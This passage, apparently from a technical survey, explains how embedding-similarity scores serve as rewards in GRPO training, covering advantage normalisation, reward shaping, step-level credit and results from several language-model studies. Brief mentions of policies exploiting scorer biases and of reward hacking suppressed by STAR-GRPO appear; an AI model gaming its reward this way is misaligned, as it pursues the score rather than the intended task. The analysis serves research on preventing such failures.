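Now suppose the four scores are 0.6395, 0.6405, 0.6385 and 0.6415. The gaps between them are a fortieth as large as before, but the advantages are still −0.45, +0.45, −1.34 and +1.34. An extra comma or a different synonym could plausibly move a cosine by a thousandth. The update would then reinforce that change in wording as strongly as it reinforces a better explanation in a group whose answers differ in quality.

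Random noise pushes the policy in different directions from one group to the next, so it slows learning but mostly cancels out. A systematic bias, such as slightly higher scores for longer answers, pushes the policy in the same direction every time. Programs often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.0001 would shrink the advantages in this example by only about 8%.

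In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the effect an "illusory advantage". They studied image-generation models, where scorers often rate similar images for the same prompt almost equally. In their experiments, one scorer's ratings kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark, and another scorer led to oversaturated colours. They attribute this to dividing by a small standard deviation, which amplifies a scorer's slight biases along with its noise.

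One remedy is to drop the groups whose scores barely differ. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a model of about seven billion parameters on questions from many subjects, with a graded score based on the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer. They removed prompts whose scores had a low standard deviation. They tied the cut-off to a moving average of recent standard deviations, because a fixed one would have been too strict at some stages of training and too loose at others. Without this filter, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 52.5% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, and from 56.5% to 55.1% on Minerva, a maths test. However, the filter can't distinguish small real differences from noise, so it also removes prompts on which the scorer makes fine but correct distinctions.

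Another remedy is to omit the division and use r minus the group mean as the advantage. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this as part of its Dr. GRPO method. The four scores around 0.64 then have advantages between −0.06 and +0.06, and the four that differ by thousandths have advantages between −0.0015 and +0.0015, so a group with nearly equal scores has little influence on the policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) compared training with and without the division on one eight-billion-parameter model, and omitting it raised the paper's main measure by 0.06 on average.

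Without division by the standard deviation, a wider spread of scores produces larger updates, so the policy learns slowly from a scorer whose cosines are close together unless the designers rescale the scores or raise the learning rate. Omitting the division also has a drawback for binary rewards. In a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them. When only one answer in a large group is correct, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it strengthens a real signal.

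Wang and colleagues propose replacing the scores with win rates. A model compares the images in a group two at a time, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They report that this reduced the drift in style and raised results on their own benchmark by 5.84%. They attribute this partly to the greater spread of win rates, but the spread alone cannot explain the gain. If the comparisons among four answers are consistent, the win rates are always 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which GRPO converts to −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same advantages as in the sky example. A win rate computed from embedding scores would therefore amplify a difference of a thousandth just as much. The improvement more likely comes from the comparison model, which processes both images together and may rank close pairs more accurately.

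A single wrong score can also distort the advantages of the other answers. Suppose the fourth explanation contains a phrase that the encoder overrates, so it scores 0.98 instead of 0.70. The group mean rises to 0.71, and the advantage of the answer that scored 0.66 drops from +0.45 to −0.32, although its own score has not changed. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) assesses each answer in two ways, uses the two assessments to estimate how reliable the score is, and gives unreliable scores less influence on the group's mean and spread. In its experiments, this suppressed runaway scores in one form of reward hacking.

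### Adding the score to other rewards

Stretching the scores matters as soon as there is a second reward, because it changes the score's share of the sum. Suppose a policy answers a multiple-choice question four times and explains each choice. The correct option earns 1 point, and an encoder compares each explanation with a reference. The last three columns give the advantages under three ways of combining the rewards:

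| Answer | Correct option | Cosine | Plain sum | Cosine times 4, then sum | Each reward normalised, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.78 | +0.92 | +0.62 | −0.21 |
| B | 1 | 0.86 | +1.08 | +1.27 | +1.73 |
| C | 0 | 0.80 | −1.08 | −1.27 | −1.73 |
| D | 0 | 0.88 | −0.92 | −0.62 | +0.21 |

In the plain sum, the cosine has little effect. Multiplying it by 4 widens the gap between the two correct answers from 0.16 to 0.65. In the last column, the program applies the GRPO formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. This gives the cosines' spread of a few hundredths as much weight as the difference between right and wrong, so the policy learns to favour wrong answer D over right answer A.

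*GDPO* (2026) nevertheless recommends normalising each reward separately, because summing first can erase distinctions. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. If one answer meets no criteria, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether the other meets one criterion or two. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives another reason. When two rewards pull in opposite directions, their sums can be almost equal, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation amplifies the remaining noise.

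*Two is better than one* (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on two rewards, combined either with separate normalisation or as a plain sum. Accuracy peaked and stayed there with separate normalisation, but peaked early and drifted down with the plain sum. This is a good argument for separate normalisation when both rewards deserve equal trust. An embedding score seldom deserves as much trust as an exact check of the answer, so it should have a smaller weight after normalisation.

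Simple arithmetic gives the weight at which a score starts to override correctness. Let the total reward be correctness plus w times the score, and suppose a correct answer scores 0.60 while a wrong one scores 0.95. The correct answer earns 1 + 0.60w and the wrong one 0.95w. The wrong answer wins when

0.95w > 1 + 0.60w, that is, when w > 1/0.35 ≈ 2.86

In general, the critical weight is 1 divided by the most by which a wrong answer's score can exceed a right one's. If scores lie between 0 and 1, this difference is at most 1, so any weight below 1 keeps every correct answer ahead. Pappone and colleagues used explanation rewards that ranged roughly from 0 to 1, with a weight of 1. A wrong choice with the best possible explanation could therefore earn at most about the same total reward as a right choice with the worst one.

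Below the critical weight, the score only ranks answers that are equally correct. Yu and colleagues defend this use by arguing that if the reference answer is 200, 199 is generally better than 1, but a binary rule treats them alike. They added their graded score to a rule-based reward on maths problems by summing the advantages. Accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.8% on TheoremQA but fell from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva.

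However, a small weight does not always limit the score's effect. Suppose w is 0.01 and all four answers about the sky are wrong. Their total rewards are 0.0062, 0.0066, 0.0058 and 0.0070, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the advantages to −0.45, +0.45, −1.34 and +1.34. Whenever all the answers in a group get the same binary reward, the score alone determines the update, and the small weight does not shrink it. On the maths problems that Bay and Yearick analysed, this would happen in 44% of groups of 8. Designers who want a small weight to have a small effect therefore have to omit the division.

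### Why a score on the final answer is not reward shaping

Reward shaping, in the strict sense, adds a reward that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The obvious ways of doing this can fail. In a university lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, the bicycle earns more by riding in a circle than by going to the goal, because it collects the bonus again on each lap. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which this happened, with the agent riding circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

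Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that a safe bonus must take. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. Whenever the policy moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which later rewards shrink with each step. Every policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it, and the reverse holds too. The bicycle now pays back on the far side of the circle whatever it gained on the near side.

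For a written answer, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the potential could be the cosine between the unfinished answer and the reference. With γ = 1, the extra rewards for an answer written in T steps add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. When γ = 1, the theorem also requires the potential to be zero at the end, after the policy has stopped writing. The sum is then −Φ(s₀), which depends on the prompt alone. Since every answer to the prompt receives the same total, the extra reward cannot change which answer is best.

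Suppose the potential is 0 for the bare prompt and 0.40, 0.65 and 0.80 after the first, second and third sentences of an answer. The policy receives +0.40, +0.25 and +0.15 as it writes, then −0.80 when it stops, for a total of 0. A reward equal to the final answer's cosine omits that last deduction, so this answer keeps 0.80, another keeps 0.95, and the difference can decide which one is best. Such a reward is therefore a new objective, which the theorem does not cover. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward not of their form may make an inferior policy the best one. The only other safe change is to multiply all rewards by a positive number or add a constant, which GRPO cancels anyway.

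GRPO would cancel true shaping as well if it gave one reward to each whole answer. The added total is the same for every answer in the group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Shaping can help only an algorithm that credits individual steps. Such an algorithm can compare the potential before and after each step, and with a good potential it can determine immediately whether the step was an improvement. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the total reward a perfect policy could still earn from each state, and that it makes learning easy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes the same distinction for control tasks between rewarding the potential itself at every step and rewarding only its improvement.

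Researchers also use "reward shaping" more loosely. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a reward equal to the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after its reasoning. If only one string is correct, this probability equals the average binary reward that the policy would earn by sampling many answers after the same reasoning. Training on it therefore pursues the same objective with less noise, though this reward doesn't have the form that Ng and colleagues require. Cosine similarity, by contrast, is not the probability or average of anything a checker would measure.

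If a question has no true reward, the score is the whole objective. No weight on the score is safe, because there is no correctness term to outweigh it. The theorem does not apply either, because it only compares a shaped reward with an original one. If the encoder gives the student who wrote "absorb" a higher score than the one who paraphrased the teacher, the best policy under the reward writes "absorb".

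### Credit for single steps

Graded scores can also assign credit within a long attempt. An agent doing a household task may take dozens of actions before it learns whether it succeeded. If GRPO uses only the final result, every action in a failed attempt gets the same negative advantage, including the correct ones. For example, the agent might find and wash the right mug in two attempts but put it in the wrong cupboard in one of them. The update then encourages washing the mug in the successful attempt and discourages it in the failed one.

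*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained model to find the good steps in failed attempts. The method, SCPO, samples eight attempts at the same task and takes the longest successful one as the reference, so no person has to supply a reference answer. A frozen joint encoder then compares each step of the failed attempts, written as an action and the resulting observation, with each step of the reference.

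A failed step earns credit if its similarity M to a reference step is at least 0.6 and that reference step lies beyond all those already credited. The credit is

(M − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4)

so a similarity of 0.8 earns 0.67, and every other step earns 0. SCPO multiplies the credit by a weight, 0.5 for household tasks, and adds it to the return for that step alone. A failed attempt that washes the mug three times can claim the washing step in the reference only once, which removes the bicycle's incentive to ride in circles.

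Xu and colleagues built SCPO on GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares steps taken from the same state in different attempts. They tested it on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Model size | Test | GiGPO | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 86.7 | 93.7 |
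| 1.5 billion parameters | WebShop | 65.0 | 74.8 |
| 7 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 90.8 | 95.3 |
| 7 billion parameters | WebShop | 72.8 | 77.5 |

The largest gains came on tasks where attempts often get partway before failing. On tasks that require placing two objects, the smaller model's success rate rose from 76.4% to 90.9%. Xu and colleagues took the GiGPO figures from that method's own paper rather than rerunning it, but they kept its training settings. HGPO, a competing method, scored within a point of SCPO on ALFWorld with the smaller model and slightly higher than SCPO on WebShop with the larger one, using a somewhat longer training run.

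Letting failed steps earn credit for the same reference step repeatedly lowered SCPO's success on ALFWorld from 93.7% to 90.1%. A drop is expected if repetition inflates the reward, but each figure averages only three runs, and the standard deviation for the full method was 4.1 points. SCPO's reward is also only a loose measure of "progress". By default, SCPO processes failed steps in an order that the training software sets by text length, so a late step can be matched to an early position in the reference. Processing them in the order they happened lowered success to 90.4%.

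Much of the credit may not have required a semantic score. In a sample of steps from early training, 74% of the credited steps exactly matched the action and observation of a step in a successful attempt, so a plain text comparison would have found them. The encoder contributed the rest and added about 10% to the time per training step.

SCPO does not meet the conditions of the shaping theorem, because it never subtracts the credit it gave when the attempt ends. It limits the possible harm by crediting each reference step at most once and by basing the part of the advantage that compares whole attempts only on the real outcome. Xu and colleagues state that this does not guarantee a better policy, since a step can resemble one from a successful attempt and still be useless or harmful where it occurs.

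The method also requires at least one success in the group, so it doesn't help on tasks where all eight attempts fail. In preliminary tests on maths and code, Xu and colleagues saw no clear improvement. They attribute this to the encoder, which could not reliably tell a correct derivation step from a subtly wrong one.

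## Language models trained on text-embedding rewards

SCPO adds its similarity score to a real measure of success. Most experiments on written answers have no such measure, or have one that covers only part of the answer, so similarity to a reference makes up most of the reward. Supervised fine-tuning is the obvious alternative. It uses the same references and takes less compute, since the policy doesn't have to generate answers. Embedding rewards have usually done better when the two were compared, but in one set of experiments a generic similarity score made a small instruction-following model much worse.

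### General instructions

In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) of Inflection AI asked whether reinforcement learning could replace supervised fine-tuning as the first stage of training after pretraining. They started from three base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B). Base models can continue a text but often fail to follow instructions. The training data were 100,000 prompts with reference answers from each of two instruction datasets, TULU and INFINITY. The policy wrote eight answers to every prompt, and each answer's reward was its cosine similarity to the reference, with a penalty for long repeated passages. They used a light KL penalty, with β set to 0.001, a tenth of the value Su and colleagues used.

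They compared two scorers. The small one, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has 33 million parameters and encodes only the first 512 tokens of an answer. The large one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, has about 240 times as many parameters and accepts up to 32,000 tokens. With each scorer, they trained the base model in one set of runs and a fine-tuned model in another.

The main test was AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed rival model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers:

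| Model and dataset | Fine-tuning | Small scorer | Large scorer | Fine-tuning, then small scorer | Fine-tuning, then large scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, TULU | 4.08 | 8.61 | 7.22 | 10.82 | 10.56 |
| Qwen-7B, TULU | 8.28 | 16.43 | 14.23 | 15.72 | 17.49 |
| Qwen-32B, TULU | 14.09 | 19.11 | 20.13 | 19.43 | 20.51 |
| Llama-8B, INFINITY | 14.92 | 11.17 | 10.83 | 24.70 | 30.51 |
| Qwen-7B, INFINITY | 21.01 | 26.34 | 30.36 | 30.73 | 31.85 |
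| Qwen-32B, INFINITY | 37.10 | 35.94 | 42.21 | 45.28 | 46.53 |

Wang and colleagues highlight the run with Qwen-7B and the small scorer on INFINITY. Reward training alone scored 26.34%, compared with 21.01% for fine-tuning alone, and reward training after fine-tuning scored 30.73%. Combining the two beat fine-tuning alone in every row, with either scorer. Replacing fine-tuning with reward training was less reliable. On INFINITY, it did worse than fine-tuning for Llama with both scorers, and slightly worse for Qwen-32B with the small one.

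Some of these results depend on the length correction. Qwen-32B trained on TULU with the small scorer wrote answers about a quarter shorter than the fine-tuned model's. Without the correction, it won 10.33% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model won 10.85%, but with the correction it had the higher win rate. On INFINITY, the model trained with the embedding reward was slightly ahead without the correction and slightly behind with it.

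The large scorer helped less than its size would suggest. It beat the small one in three of the six direct runs and in five of the six that followed fine-tuning, and the average gains were 1.2 and 1.8 points, respectively. Wang and colleagues propose that small policies learn better from simple signals, while large ones can use a large encoder's finer distinctions. The results for Qwen-7B don't fit this well, since the large scorer lowered its score by two points on TULU but raised it by four on INFINITY. The tables give one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

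Wang and colleagues also ran 18 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, code and bias. By their count, training on the embedding reward beat fine-tuning on between 9 and 16 of them, depending on the model and dataset. Often it won because fine-tuning had made the model worse. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, Llama scored 32.95 before any training, 23.11 after fine-tuning on TULU and 32.72 after training on the embedding reward, which preserved what the model knew but added nothing. The reward also produced real gains, such as Qwen-32B's rise from 84.61 to 91.66 on the maths problems of GSM8K, compared with 87.95 after fine-tuning.

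Large updates may be one reason for the damage. Fine-tuning used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for all models, ten to thirty times the rates that Wang and colleagues tuned for reinforcement learning. The two methods don't need equal rates, but fine-tuning at a lower rate might have done less damage.

On IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether an answer obeys explicit instructions such as a length limit, Llama scored much lower after training on the embedding reward than after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on TULU raised its score from 17.99 to 58.39, while training on the embedding reward gave 20.62 with the small scorer and 13.67 with the large one. On INFINITY, fine-tuning gave 46.16 and the embedding reward gave less than 18 with either scorer. For the Qwen models, the embedding reward trailed fine-tuning by smaller margins on TULU and beat it on INFINITY. After training on TULU,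 all three models also scored lower with the embedding reward than with fine-tuning on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

One explanation is that the cosine barely changes when an answer breaks a formatting rule or a program contains one wrong symbol. The starting policy also matters, since the same reward raised IFEval scores when it was applied after fine-tuning on TULU, from 58.39 to 65.83 for Llama and from 68.23 to 81.53 for Qwen-32B, both with the large scorer. A model that almost never follows a rule produces few good examples to reinforce, however well the scorer can identify them.

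These runs show that reinforcement learning on an embedding score can improve on fine-tuning, but none of them compares cosine similarity with another reward, so they can't show whether word overlap or an LLM judge would have done the same. Wang and colleagues mention trained reward models as an alternative that still needs testing.

### Explanations of exam answers

Pappone and colleagues compared an embedding reward with ROUGE-L and an LLM judge in separate runs, keeping the rewards for the correct option, the format and the reasoning section. Their policy was an Italian version of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. They continued its pretraining on 28 textbooks, about four million tokens, then fine-tuned it on medical-school entrance questions from 2011 to 2024 with explanations by tutors. Finally, they trained it for 1,000 steps of GRPO with six answers per group.

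Three language models then compared the explanations in anonymous pairs for logical soundness, clarity, completeness and focus. Pappone and colleagues converted the results to Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of D points corresponds to winning with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

which gives the last column of this table:

| Training | Elo rating | Chance that the embedding-trained model wins |
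|---|---|---|
| Embedding reward | 1554.4 | – |
| Embedding and ROUGE-L rewards | 1542.3 | 52% |
| ROUGE-L reward | 1507.1 | 57% |
| Textbooks only | 1503.8 | 57% |
| Textbooks and fine-tuning | 1484.7 | 60% |
| LLM judge as reward | 1480.6 | 60% |
| Original model | 1466.8 | 62% |

The embedding reward ranked first, but by modest margins. It would win about four in seven comparisons against ROUGE-L, and its small lead over the two rewards combined could be due to chance. ROUGE-L did hardly better than training on the textbooks.

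Accuracy was nearly the same with all three rewards, at 0.581 for the embedding score and 0.580 for each of the others, compared with 0.465 for the original model. This is expected because every run also rewarded the correct option by exact match. The embedding score seems to have changed how the policy explained its choices but not how often it chose correctly.

The policy trained on an LLM judge's scores was rated surprisingly low. Training on one language model's scores should help when other language models do the rating, yet this policy did no better than the fine-tuned model it started from. Pappone and colleagues report that its ratings also varied more from run to run. The judge's scores may have been too noisy to learn from. The result is stronger evidence against this judge reward than against judges in general.

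No tutor or student rated the explanations. Language models can identify clear and complete text, but the experiment did not measure whether the explanations help applicants understand the material.

It is also unclear which model Pappone and colleagues used as the scorer. They describe it as an "encoder-only" transformer, which relates every token to those on both sides, and name it as qwen3-0.6B. But the Qwen3 language models are decoders, in which each token's representation depends only on the tokens before it. The researchers may have used the Qwen3 embedding model of the same size, which is a decoder trained further to compare texts. If they used the plain language model instead, it had not been trained to place related explanations close together, and the success of the reward would be more surprising.

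### Adding a language without losing another

Fine-tuning on narrow data can make a model forget what it knew. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that was competent in Chinese and weak in Tibetan. They trained it to translate between the two languages and to write Tibetan headlines. They first fine-tuned it briefly on 5,000 examples so that it could produce Tibetan at all. They then ran GRPO with a reward for embedding similarity and a language check, using about 90,000 further sentence pairs for translation and about 15,000 examples for headlines.

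This second stage raised the average similarity of the policy's translations to the references from 0.56 to 0.72, as expected, since similarity was the reward. BLEU, which was not part of the reward, also rose, from 0.395 to 0.452, so the policy did more than exploit quirks of the encoder.

The harder comparison was with a model fine-tuned on all the same data. GPT-5.2 chose between the two models' outputs without knowing which was which, and CMRC, a test of Chinese reading comprehension, measured what each had retained:

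| Measure | Translation, fine-tuning | Translation, embedding reward | Headlines, fine-tuning | Headlines, embedding reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU-4 or ROUGE-L) | 0.6006 | 0.4519 | 0.3095 | 0.2530 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.8282 | 0.7164 | 0.6499 | 0.6404 |
| Share of comparisons won | 59.2% | 33.5% | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| CMRC average | 41.82 | 46.97 | 44.20 | 45.10 |

Fine-tuning clearly beat reinforcement learning on translation, even on embedding similarity, which the reinforcement learning policy was trained to maximise. The reinforcement learning run must therefore have ended far below the highest reward available. It made one pass through the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, while fine-tuning made three passes at a rate forty times as high.

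The policy trained on embedding rewards may have kept its five-point lead on CMRC simply because it changed less, though Zhang and colleagues present the lead as evidence that these rewards protect existing abilities. A model that has learned less of a new task will usually have forgotten less of the old one, whatever the reward. Their main table omits the original model's CMRC score, so the size of each loss is unclear. A fairer test would stop fine-tuning once the fine-tuned model translated as well as the embedding-reward policy, then compare their Chinese scores.

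The results on headline writing are better evidence for the reward than those on translation. Both models kept similar Chinese ability, and the judge preferred the embedding-trained one although its headlines shared fewer words with the references. Many different headlines can suit the same article, but much of the translation data comes from a narrow collection of image descriptions, whose sentences can be translated in fewer ways. An embedding reward should help more on tasks with many acceptable answers, but two tasks are too few to establish this pattern.

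Each model was then trained on another 1,000 headline examples to test whether learning to translate had prepared it for headlines. The model trained earlier on the embedding reward had a higher similarity score (0.569 against 0.546) and an almost identical ROUGE-L score. The advantage is slight and appears only on the measure closest to the model's earlier reward.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the reward on the translation task. A reward combining embedding similarity with the language check gave a final similarity of 0.716. Replacing the embedding score with BLEU gave 0.638, and using all three gave 0.618. Without the language check, BLEU and the embedding score together gave only 0.231, because the policy mixed Tibetan and Chinese. The comparison favours the embedding reward because it measures results by embedding similarity. It is hard to explain why adding the embedding score to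 BLEU and the language check lowered that similarity. The two scores may interfere with each other when they rank answers differently, or results may vary by a few hundredths between runs.

### A comparison with true rewards

Without a checker, researchers cannot measure how much worse an embedding reward is than a perfect one. They can estimate the difference on a task that has a checker by training one policy with the checker and another with only the embedding reward. Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison on a reasoning task in an ICLR workshop paper, *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning*. They report that the policy trained on embedding distances matched the one trained on the true rewards.

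Their reward is a weighted distance between the embedding of the generated answer and that of the labelled one. Without weights, this would add little to cosine similarity, because for embeddings of length 1

‖a − r‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, r)

so the closest answer is always the one with the highest cosine. Weights can change the order. One simple version multiplies the squared difference at each position k by a weight w:

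distance = Σₖ wₖ (aₖ − rₖ)²

Suppose two answers differ from the reference by (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), so both have an unweighted squared distance of 0.10. If the second position reflects whether an answer says "scatter" or "absorb", a designer could weight the two positions by 0.2 and 1.8. The squared distances then become 0.036 and 0.164, so the answers get different scores, while under the plain cosine they would get the same score.

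Benechehab and colleagues describe their rewards as learned from supervised data, without extra annotation. *From Data to Rewards*, a 2025 preprint from largely the same group, approaches the problem through bilevel optimisation, which nests one optimisation problem inside another. Learned weights could address the criticism that cosine similarity ignores distinctions the encoder retains.

The result may not extend to answers that cannot be checked. The labels in reasoning tasks are often short, and the embedding distance between two short answers can behave much like an exact match. An encoder can misjudge an explanation of several sentences in many more ways, so a reward that replaces a checker for short answers could still fail for explanations.

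### A scorer trained on ratings

The encoders so far learned which texts belong together and had no training in which answers are good. Li and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments used GRPO with several graded scorers, built one of those scorers to predict quality directly. PrefBERT is a version of ModernBERT, an encoder with about 150 million parameters. It is a joint encoder and pools the reference and the answer into one list of numbers, h. A final layer converts the list into a score:

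score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts w, b and the encoder itself. The formula keeps the score between 0 and 1 whatever the input.

The training set contained about 19,000 examples, each with a reference, an answer and a quality rating from 1 to 5, which Li and colleagues describe as human ratings. They drew the examples from two existing collections, one with ratings of long answers on qualities such as emotional intelligence, and the other with ratings of mostly shorter answers for correctness. A rating s became a target of (s − 1)/4, so 4 out of 5 became 0.75. Training reduced PrefBERT's average squared error against these targets. If it predicted 0.65 for an answer rated 4, the squared error was 0.01.

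They then trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on a mixture of about 29,500 prompts. Some came from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Others came from Alpaca, whose reference answers an older OpenAI model wrote, and from LongForm, which pairs existing documents with invented instructions. Separate runs used PrefBERT, BERTScore, ROUGE-L or GRM-llama-3B, a three-billion-parameter reward model that scores answers without a reference. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5, and for the larger policy so did people:

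| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| GRM-llama-3B | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 |

Training on PrefBERT rewards raised GPT-4's ratings of both policies and put the smaller one above an untrained model with seven billion parameters, which scored 3.69. Training on BERTScore, which also compares embeddings, lowered both policies' ratings, slightly for the larger one and severely for the smaller one.

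The human ratings show smaller differences. Four of the authors rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They rated the PrefBERT policy highest among the trained models, but the BERTScore policy was level with the untrained model and the ROUGE-L policy was slightly ahead of both. PrefBERT's overall mean is listed as 3.36, which is lower than its means on all three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), so one figure must be wrong or cover a different set of answers. If the dataset means are right, PrefBERT's advantage is larger than the overall mean suggests.

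PrefBERT's lead is clearer in the share of answers rated at least 4, which was 51.0% for PrefBERT, about 41.5% for both BERTScore and ROUGE-L, and 37.8% for the untrained model. Li and colleagues examined 26 cases where the annotators preferred the PrefBERT policy to the untrained model. The improvements were mostly in following explicit constraints, such as a request for two sentences, and in smoother writing. The policy had also learned to use headings, lists and similar markup, which appeared in 81% of its answers, compared with 29% before training, and the annotators often commented on the readability. Part of the gain may therefore come from layout, which would have little effect on the cosine similarity between semantic embeddings.

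### Why generic similarity helped some policies and not others

BERTScore's poor showing looks like a contradiction of the other results, but the experiments differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Starting policy | Score | Reference answers | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Base models and fine-tuned versions, 7–32 billion parameters | Cosine of whole answers | Two instruction datasets | Penalty for repetition |
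| Pappone and colleagues | Model fine-tuned on exam explanations, 8 billion | Cosine of whole answers, minus a baseline | Tutors' explanations | Correct option, format, reasoning section |
| Zhang and colleagues | Model briefly fine-tuned in Tibetan, 4 billion | Cosine of whole answers, above a threshold | Translations and headlines | Language check |
| Li and colleagues, BERTScore runs | Instruction-tuned models, 1.5 and 3 billion | Average of word-by-word matches | Forum posts, model answers, existing documents | None |

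Li and colleagues themselves suggest that the signal was too weak to learn from, since the average BERTScore reward rose by only 0.25 during training and ROUGE-L by 0.05. This is doubtful, because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. GPT-4's rating of the smaller model also fell by 0.74, which would not have happened if the policy had learned nothing. The reward was evidently strong enough to change the policy for the worse.

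The quality of the references relative to the policy is a better candidate. A similarity reward pulls answers towards the references, so it should help only when they are better than what the policy already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on the references roughly indicates whether they are. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on INFINITY raised Qwen-32B's win rate from 5.97% to 37.10%, so the model had a lot to learn from the references. Li and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions well, and fine-tuning the larger one on the references lowered its score by a full point. They blame the casual and sometimes inaccurate forum posts in ELI5. After training on them, the model sometimes answered "I don't know".

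The results for individual datasets partly support this explanation. For the smaller policy, BERTScore training lowered GPT-4's rating by 1.27 on ELI5 and by about 0.4 on each of the other two datasets. But if ratings fell because the policy already wrote better answers than its references, the larger, stronger policy should have lost more, and it lost only about 0.1 on each dataset. The published results do not explain why it lost less.

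Poor references can't be the full explanation, because PrefBERT compared answers with the same forum posts and improved both policies. It may have learned from the ratings to score clear, complete answers highly even when the reference is thin. This is conjecture, since Li and colleagues did not test how much PrefBERT's scores depend on the reference. They could test this by having it score the same answers with a different reference or none.

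Fine-tuning results also don't reliably predict whether an embedding reward will work. On TULU, fine-tuning lowered Qwen-7B's win rate from 8.98% to 8.28%, while training with the small embedding scorer raised it to 16.43%. Pappone and colleagues likewise saw ratings fall after fine-tuning on explanations and rise after training on similarity to the same kind of explanation. Fine-tuning teaches the model to copy a reference's wording and style along with its content. An embedding reward compares whole answers, which leaves the model freer to word the content differently, so it may learn more from a mediocre reference.

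BERTScore allows less of that freedom because it matches each word to a counterpart, but this may work less well for longer answers. In the 2019 work on summaries, BERTScore training improved texts of one or a few sentences, while the references here averaged 185 words. An answer of that length can score higher by matching the reference's general vocabulary without getting the main point right. Li and colleagues found that the BERTScore and ROUGE-L policies gave generic definitions of machine learning and robotics when prompted to categorise the technologies. A link between length and failure is plausible, but no experiment here varied length alone.

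The additional rewards probably also contributed. Removing the language check ruined the Tibetan translations, so at least one of the successful set-ups depended on a second reward. The policies trained on BERTScore had only the score and the KL penalty. It is harder to say what a second reward could have added for them, since forum questions have no correct option or required format to check.

The measured differences between policies depend partly on the judge. GPT-4 rated the GRM-llama-3B policy highest of all the trained policies, at 3.99, while people rated it 2.55 and disliked the length of its answers, which averaged 710 words. People also saw no harm from BERTScore in the larger policy. GPT-4 found the severe drop in the smaller policy, for which there are no reported human ratings. The other studies also relied on language models to judge gains, except on benchmarks with fixed answers.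 Wang and colleagues corrected for length, which removes the most familiar bias of such judges but leaves others, such as a bias toward particular formats.

Li and colleagues did not train a policy on the cosine between whole-answer embeddings, the reward that worked for the other groups. Adding just this scorer to their set-up would separate some of these explanations. If it helped their policies, word-by-word matching would be the problem, but if it hurt them as BERTScore did, the problem might be the references.

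## Agents rewarded by image-and-text embeddings

Embedding rewards can also train agents that act in a visible world, such as simulated robots. Because CLIP places images and texts in one shared space, a program can compare an image of the current state with a sentence describing the goal. The sentence replaces the reference answer, and the reward for a state s is

R(s) = cos(embedding of an image of s, embedding of the goal sentence)

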